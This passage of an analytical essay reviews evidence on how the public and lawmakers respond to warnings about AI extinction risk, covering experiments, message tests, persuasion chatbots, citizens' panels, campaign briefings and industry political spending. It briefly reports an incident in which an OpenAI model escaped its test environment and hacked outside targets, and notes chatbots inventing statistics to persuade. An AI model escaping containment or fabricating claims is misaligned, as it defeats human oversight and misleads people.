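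Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three randomised experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were American. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second saw headlines about present harms, and a third saw headlines about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

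The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the difference between people who saw extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating of AI's present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
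|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if all were false, so the researchers adjusted their *p*-values. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one sign of distraction, narrowly missed the threshold (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published *p*-value for impact in that experiment implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction was probably slight.

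This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. Participants also still rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe. But people can give high ratings to as many problems as they like, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments don't test whether extinction warnings crowd out other problems in newspapers and legislatures. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues from other evidence that the warnings probably haven't done so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones, a more cautious claim than the title of the article she co-wrote.

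*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses these experiments to argue for a stronger claim, that one worry about AI tends to increase another. The rise of 0.18 supports this, but the corresponding rise of 0.12 in the third experiment was not significant after adjustment, so the two kinds of worry could be independent.

### Extinction or nearby harms as the message

Campaigners also disagree about which message would get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written mainly by staff of the Seismic Foundation, argues that they should begin with harms to jobs, children and relationships, which people can relate to their own lives. Once enough people demanded action on these harms, the paper argues, governments could adopt safety tests and independent audits, which would also help prevent a catastrophe.

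The paper supports this with data on internet searches. The 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit on AI safety later that year hardly affected searches for "AI regulation". Searches rose in August 2025, after newspapers linked the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, to his conversations with a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting action. The data also show the effect of a news event rather than a campaign message.

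The main evidence is an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each question, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, based on whether the message would make them take action such as signing a petition. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), and sampling error should be small. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, closely followed by children, and extinction risk ranked last.

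The data do not support all of the paper's conclusions. Its summary says that extinction risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which fits poorly with the paper's theory that people avoid reminders of death.

Each theme was also judged on only three messages. The average for mental health was low largely because of one odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's position too.

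A more basic limitation is that this method, maximum difference scaling, only ranks messages against each other. One theme has to come last even if all six make people more willing to act, and without a control group the study can't show whether they do. People also had to predict their own behaviour. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own job as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular message might therefore lead few people to petition.

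The paper acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that death avoidance affects how people respond to warnings about AI, but still suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the extinction message. Johanna's experiment suggests otherwise, since readers of the frightening article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. The effects were fairly small, and nobody checked whether people did what they said.

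People who favour stating the extinction risk directly have several replies. Soares says that audiences notice when somebody raises a milder worry in place of the real one. Wilson's case for public outreach suggests another reply, that milder worries may not lead the public to demand a delay. Wilson argues that research on controlling AI needs far more time than competing companies will allow, and that only public pressure can win that time. A parent who worries about chatbots has reason to want age limits, but not necessarily to want companies to delay a more powerful system. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that campaigns about nearby harms could stall at measures like age limits.

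This reply seems right to me if the aim is a slowdown or a halt, but it is less convincing if the aim is compulsory testing and audits, which people support for many other reasons. Neither the reply nor Kestin and Soares's survey of their self-selected Harvard audience shows that the direct message works on the general public. Advocates are still working out what to say. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a 2026 gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, and other panellists discussed how to tell ordinary people that AI could wipe out humanity.

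The newest test suggests that the two messages can be combined. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Both scripts began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risk.

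In the first round, the script told people to take the risk of catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account made a danger that had sounded like conjecture seem real.

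Focus groups are too small and too carefully selected to show how common a reaction is. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response, so some may have been reacting to familiar films. Still, the result suggests how events and explanations can work together. Most participants had not heard about the incident, which had happened weeks earlier, and it affected their views only when somebody told them about it. In the first round, Engagious found that participants supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners could win support for moderate rules without the extinction argument.

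### Understanding, consistency and durability

Organisations that want the public to worry more ran several of these studies, but academics without that aim found effects in the same direction.

| Study | People | Compared with | Effect straight afterwards | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 | Their earlier answers | +6.8 points in estimated chance of extinction | The Observatory |
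| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 | Their earlier answers | +0.7 to +1.5 in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 | The Observatory |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Control group | 9% call the risk extremely high, against 2% | Oxford student with money from Lightspeed Grants |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Their earlier answers and an irrelevant argument | +1.3 points in estimated chance of catastrophe | AI Impacts |
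| Wilson | 100 | Nothing | 79% say they are more concerned | Wilson |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Control group | +0.25 to +0.28 in AI's rated capability for catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5 | University of Zurich researchers |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | 1,063 | Other messages | Extinction ranks last of six themes | Seismic Foundation and partners |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | Their earlier answers | Less favourable view of AI's impact on society | US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry |
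| Engagious | Focus groups | An earlier script | Catastrophe seems more plausible | Research firm, no client named |

Little is known about whether people can restate the argument, which is the first of the five tests of a reasonable response. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood, which is a poor substitute for asking them to explain. The reading test by Hou and colleagues is more useful. It required at least seven correct answers out of nine, and 97 of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet passed, compared with 718 of the 800 who read neutral texts. Most people can evidently follow an article about catastrophic risk with some care, but the test doesn't establish that they could explain why a capable machine might become uncontrollable.

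The polls by AI Impacts give only slight evidence that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. Equivalent questions also produced inconsistent results. In the third experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (about 6% of its range), but by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale (about 3%). In the AI Impacts polls, results from buttons and sliders differed even more clearly.

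People do better at weighing counterarguments and judging who is speaking. They lowered their estimates when they saw objections, and they responded more to news outlets they trusted. A warning from company chiefs was not enough to persuade the conservatives in the Engagious groups. This suggests that people don't accept every alarming message, although trust in an outlet is partly a shortcut.

How long these effects last is unknown, because all of the studies took their last measurement in the same session as the message. Georgiadis cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a more recent experiment on other topics, reports that conversations with an AI system changed people's attitudes by 12.9 points on the day but by only 1.9 points when researchers asked again, typically ten months later.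 The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

If the 6.8-point rise in Georgiadis's study faded at the same rate as the AI system's effect, about 1 point would remain after ten months. At the human persuaders' rate, about 0.4 points would remain. Those rates come from conversations and may not apply to an article, and a frightening idea may stay in people's minds longer than a policy argument does. The effect of a single political message commonly fades like this, so fading would not be a reason to doubt people's judgement of AI risk in particular.

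## Talks, conversations, citizens' panels and briefings

People in the short-text experiments read an argument for a few minutes and couldn't ask anyone about it. People who go to a talk, use a chatbot, sit on a citizens' panel or meet a campaigner have more time and can raise objections, so these settings are a fairer test of whether people understand AI risk when it is explained plainly. But the participants are rarely typical, because most people won't give up an evening or a weekend to discuss AI.

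### A book talk at Harvard

About 180 people came to hear Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able to interpret human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

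Attendees estimated, before and after, the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer of their 89 matched participants rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%). The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is a better measure of the change, because with ranges this wide the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answer. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

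Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 29 to 6 only about once in 8,500 trials. So something about the evening raised people's estimates, most of all among those who had heard least about the subject.

| Had heard of the argument before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
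| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if people respond to reasons, since an argument shouldn't move anyone much the second time they hear it. But people with loosely held opinions also give way most easily to a confident speaker, which would produce the same pattern. The question about familiarity came only at the end, so some people who were surprised by the talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known little. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

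The audience was far from typical even before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although nobody asked them to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. About 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who find the idea absurd mostly didn't attend, so the study can't show how they would have reacted. It may also have missed some attendees who were unimpressed, because 40 people who answered before the talk have no matched answer from after it.

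The study also had no control group. Sitting among people who took the danger seriously, and then seeing the same question again, could have changed the audience's views, though no news story could have done so in an hour. A better design would have sent a random half of the audience to hear a speaker who thinks the danger is remote. The answers were anonymous, which reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to please the speaker.

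Estimates rose despite Kestin's objections, whereas most readers who saw counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls lowered theirs. One difference is that Soares was there to reply. A debate with an opponent as well prepared as Soares would be a harder test.

### Chatbots that explain the danger

In a private conversation, an explanation can start from the listener's own doubts. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Mikhail Samin (2025) describes doing this with people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He worked out from their questions which part of the argument they were missing, then explained it. He then helped build a chatbot that does the same, and he estimates that about a third of its replies are "basically perfect".

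Users can rate how helpful each of the chatbot's messages was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. The ratings are hard to interpret because a message can be helpful without changing anyone's mind, and at least one person gave a zero because they already agreed. Samin also worries that people who rate replies may differ from those who don't.

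One critic posted a conversation in which the chatbot attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a research paper that contained neither, and gave links that didn't work. He called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot". Samin answered that the page warns users about invented links and that few conversations depend on survey figures. He added that the chatbot had also said, in the same conversation, that surveys don't show most researchers expecting extinction. This is a fair defence against the charge of deliberate deception, but a newcomer who didn't check the links would still be left with a false statistic.

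Another reader asked whether the same method could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. Samin replied that the method depends on being right, since most conversations are about the arguments themselves. He keeps the chatbot's instructions private, partly because he fears someone could alter them to argue for anything, true or not. If that fear is justified, the chatbot's success in persuading people can't show that its case is sound.

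AIGSI × AISGF, the partnership behind the chatbot, claims in its appeal for funds that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". The ratings can't confirm this, because no chatbot argues the other side in these conversations. Making the chatbot more open-minded would also be technically difficult. In a comment on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* at the forum LessWrong, a developer of a similar chatbot for AI Safety Info wrote that language models tend to stick rigidly to a view in their instructions. His team had improved their chatbot a lot but had not managed to make it show curiosity about what users think.

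### What makes a conversation persuasive

Research on ordinary politics provides far better evidence on chatbot persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed an issue such as housing or immigration with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a percentage scale, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

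A conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, changed people's opinions by 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. That is an advantage of 52%, which implies a change of about 7 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation. With GPT-4o, an earlier model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. In the experiment described in the previous section, about 15% of a chatbot's effect remained after ten months, which suggests that much of what is left after one month fades too.

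The researchers gave the models eight different sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present facts and evidence. The factual approach worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

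Giving the models information about each participant, including the reasons for their initial view, added only 0.43 points on average. This casts some doubt on Samin's theory that finding each person's missing piece persuades them. The doubt is limited because even models without this information could respond to what participants typed.

Another language model, with access to web search, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (correlation 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when it had the factual instructions, compared with 78% when it had other instructions.

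Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if somebody combined every feature that increased persuasion.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. In the most persuasive conversations, a listener would hear six or seven false claims in a few minutes and end up more convinced than usual.

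People apparently responded to the amount of evidence offered, and falsehood itself did not seem to persuade them. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Relying on the amount of evidence is reasonable when people can't check each claim, but it leaves them exposed to a speaker who makes claims faster than anyone can verify them.

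So a change of mind after an explanation of AI risk doesn't prove that the listener understood it. The same methods moved people towards both left-wing and right-wing positions on British politics, so they don't depend on the position being correct. People can also agree with an argument without being able to restate it or find its weakest step. A user of Samin's chatbot might become much more worried after reading twenty facts, some of them invented, and still be unable to say why a capable machine might escape human control. A researcher could test users' understanding by asking them to explain the risk a week later, or by giving half of them a chatbot that pads a poor argument with irrelevant facts.

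Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, say that a central challenge is distinguishing the beneficial influence of language models from the harmful kind. One possible standard is what people think after hearing several sides and having time to reflect, conditions that organisers of citizens' panels try to provide.

### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a sample that resembles the population answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Meta held one in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should imitate humans or use a person's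 past conversations. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.

Participants viewed AI more favourably afterwards. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by just over 4 points in Brazil and Germany. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in the United States and Spain. It is a good sign that both rose, because an event that merely put people in a good mood would probably have led them to play down AI's faults.

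This exercise had a control group of 1,108 people who had also said they were interested in taking part, which removes some of the self-selection that weakens the Harvard study. However, the increases in favourable views were measured only against participants' own earlier answers, so something besides the discussions may also have contributed. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some may have come to view AI more favourably because they had tried it.

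In a newer exercise involving more companies, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated in November 2025 on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the industry partners. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

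Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if users kept some control, for example by approving an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These conditions are sensible, and requiring approval is a small-scale form of human control. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the forum, states that the aim was to get feedback on questions the industry was already considering.

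Panels without a company agenda have also covered narrow topics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The national and Colorado control groups had 273 and 67 people. Pop Stefanija and Heyman's *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on using AI to distribute electricity during brownouts.

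### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members than a deliberative poll, and its members write their own recommendations. In the one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, members also chose their topics. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to give up four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them to match the population on age, sex, education and politics. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz funded the assembly, with no money from AI companies.

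Members heard a professor from the centre explain how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament talked about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty, and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke about the transition to AI. The members then sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five and agreed on 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit companies' ethical conduct.

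None of the 20 proposals is about keeping advanced AI under control. Yet in the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. The concern did appear in the preamble, where members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. They may have left control out of the proposals because they thought other matters were more urgent or easier for Switzerland to deal with, or because nobody explained what such a proposal might say.

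By the end of the assembly, members viewed AI more favourably on average. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group. Members gave the university's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and listed EPFL among the possible recipients. As the sponsor, EPFL therefore had an interest in the result. The members may have wanted this funding anyway, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the earlier survey.

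| Exercise | Members of the public | Who organised or supported it | Were extinction or loss of control on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Meta, with Stanford | No, only chatbot behaviour |
| National deliberation, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | Stanford | No, only decision-making algorithms |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Stanford and six companies | Only as users' control over their own agents |
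| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | EPFL AI Center and a foundation | Members could raise them, and mentioned control in the preamble |

People have also become more supportive of AI after deliberation in other settings. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an experiment with a control group, by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and others, in which people became more supportive of particular uses of AI in decision-making after learning about them. The deficit model predicts this result. But people who hear about extinction usually become more worried, as the Harvard audience did. So whether people become more supportive or more worried seems to depend heavily on which aspect of AI they spend their time on.

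A company that sponsors a discussion of chatbots can influence the result by choosing the subject, even if the discussion is scrupulously balanced. This lends some support to the claim that industry messaging shapes what people think. The choice isn't in itself dishonest, since a company that designs chatbots has ordinary reasons to ask how they should behave. But these panels are not evidence that informed citizens are relaxed about superintelligence, because the organisers never asked participants to consider it.

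People disagree about whether a citizens' panel could handle the question. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks which parts of AI governance suit such bodies. Forty citizens can't settle whether a future machine would escape control when experts can't, but they could say how much risk they would accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a 2026 proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, which could test this. The proposal came from a meeting of stakeholders, not from randomly chosen citizens.

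### Briefings for lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI has put the extinction argument directly to politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes this work. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She got many of the 45-minute meetings by writing to parliamentarians she didn't know and following up relentlessly.

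About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and had used it mainly for simple tasks such as help with a speech. This fits Alfour's claim that most policymakers lack information about the danger. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Others doubted that governments could manage advanced AI, since governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

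García Martínez first shows people the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and its list of signatories, and only then explains why the signatories are worried. She writes that if she simply said AI poses an extinction risk, people would ask "How so?", and that she lacks the authority to convince them alone. She tells those who suspect chief executives of exaggerating to attract investment that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

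Because the briefings appeal to authority before explaining the risk, they are an imperfect test of whether people understand AI risk when it is explained plainly. A politician might sign out of respect for Nobel laureates without following the reasoning. The approach may also work better on politicians than on voters, since warnings from company chiefs did not move the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

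Her advice on how to explain the risk differs from what the persuasion experiments would suggest. She warns against packing a pitch with detail, because people may find it convincing on the day but soon forget it. Parliamentarians also have to justify their position to constituents and colleagues, so she gives them short points they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". The phrase means that engineers train an AI system on data rather than writing its abilities line by line, so even its makers understand little of how it works. Her aim is close to the first test of a reasonable response, that people can restate the argument in their own words, but she doesn't report checking whether the parliamentarians could.

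One in three of the lawmakers, about 24, publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calls for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. The result supports Soares's view that plain talk about extinction need not repel politicians, and it is better evidence than a survey score because the lawmakers committed themselves publicly.

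It is still a campaign group's report on its own success. Some of the lawmakers may have agreed beforehand, and those who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. The campaign also asked for regulation that British voters already wanted. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% said developers should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. García Martínez used this poll in her meetings, so a politician could sign mainly because the policy was popular.

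ControlAI has since made a more demanding request in the United States, where its director is Connor Leahy, one of the writers of *The Compendium*. The group says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on the extinction risk from superintelligence and the case for a worldwide ban on developing it, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure effort more than persuasion. The briefing figure combines members of Congress with their aides, and ControlAI doesn't say how many members took a public position afterwards, so there is no American equivalent of the British one-in-three figure.

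Some Canadian politicians have publicly backed a ban on superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists supporters of a 2026 call for an international agreement to prohibit it, including four Conservative MPs, seven senators and a Bloc Québécois member who signed on behalf of his party's MPs. Support from different parties suggests that the issue has not yet become partisan in Canada. But because one member signed for all the Bloc's MPs, it is hard to know how many of them have heard the argument or accepted it.

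## What AI companies and their political groups tell the public

The AI industry's messages to the public are more varied than the talk of benefits that British parliamentarians described to ControlAI. Companies and their political groups have promised jobs or an easier life, warned about China and attacked campaigners, and in 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. The messages often conflict, partly because rival companies and investors pay for them.

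### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, the super PAC that commissioned the optimistic RMG poll, launched in August 2025. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports from federal filings that the group has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The Brockmans gave $25 million of this, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) ties the other $100 million to the firm. Reuters reports only $50 million from the firm and its founders, perhaps because it counted fewer of the gifts.

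Its main rival is Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, one Democrat and one Republican, to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The rest is "dark money", from donors the law doesn't require the group to name.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
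|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Known gifts from them | $125 million | $40 million |
| Aim | One national standard, with few restrictions on developers | Stricter rules and safeguards |
| Super PAC aimed at Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC aimed at Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

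*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But by Koltai's figures, Public First Action has passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers all $40 million it gave, the $24.3 million must have come from other donors. Anthropic's gift may still have supported the election spending indirectly, by paying for other work and leaving more of the other donors' money for elections.

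Journalists often call Leading the Future the OpenAI network, which is only partly accurate. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that the company has provided no money, but the Los Angeles Times reports that its global policy chief was involved in conceiving the group. The Brockmans have since backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters.

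The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests through its own super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 elections. The center campaigns against big money in politics and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary citizens.

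### Advertisements that leave AI out

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from both networks and found that they often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

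Leading the Future took this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which supported friendly candidates in 2024 with advertisements about whatever voters already cared about. Such advertisements may change who writes the laws, but they can hardly change what people think about AI risk. Most people who argue that industry messaging shapes public opinion cite the networks' total spending, so they probably overstate how much is spent on shaping opinion about AI.

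Agencies that advertise AI products have also learned to avoid the term "AI". In Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?*, Howard Laubscher of the agency VML says the term's connotation is "completely negative" and recommends describing what a product does for people instead. Nika Rastakhiz of Mother LA aims only for feelings "a couple notches above apathy" and looks for uses that are surprising but hard to object to, such as a tool that helps rescue stray dogs. She roughly estimates that at least 90% of what people say about AI has an "ick" quality.

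These impressions come from people who profit when clients think their problem is difficult, but they fit the surveys. They suggest that companies, while trying to change public opinion, also adapt their messages to it, so when a message resembles public opinion, the opinion may have come first.

### Jobs, data centres and a national standard

Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, does advertise about AI. When it launched in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group mainly called for one set of federal rules instead of different laws in each state.

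The group soon claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had recruited most of them through advertisements on Google and Meta. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help the United States "beat China" and keep jobs at home. By early March 2026, they had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, which is about 5 cents per view and just over a dollar per supporter.

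One of them urged viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard". But the group and its affiliates have never explained in detail what the standard should contain, and they have supported efforts to overturn state laws. The group also drafted a letter that supporters can send to ask legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who wants strict national rules could therefore join a campaign against existing rules.

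OpenAI also wants national rules, but different ones. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports for the most advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It also promised to support state laws until Congress acts. When most people in a poll support a "national standard", both groups can claim the public agrees with them.

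The promise of jobs and investment appears most often in advertisements about data centres. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, has set up groups in eight states since 2024, with names such as Virginia Connects. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the groups' advertisements in five of those states have drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube, though this total may include many repeat views by the same person.

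The coalition's groups promise "good-paying jobs" and claim that data centres pay their own energy costs. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, told Moore that the claim about energy costs is mostly untrue for new power plants, and that some agreements for power lines pass costs on to all consumers.

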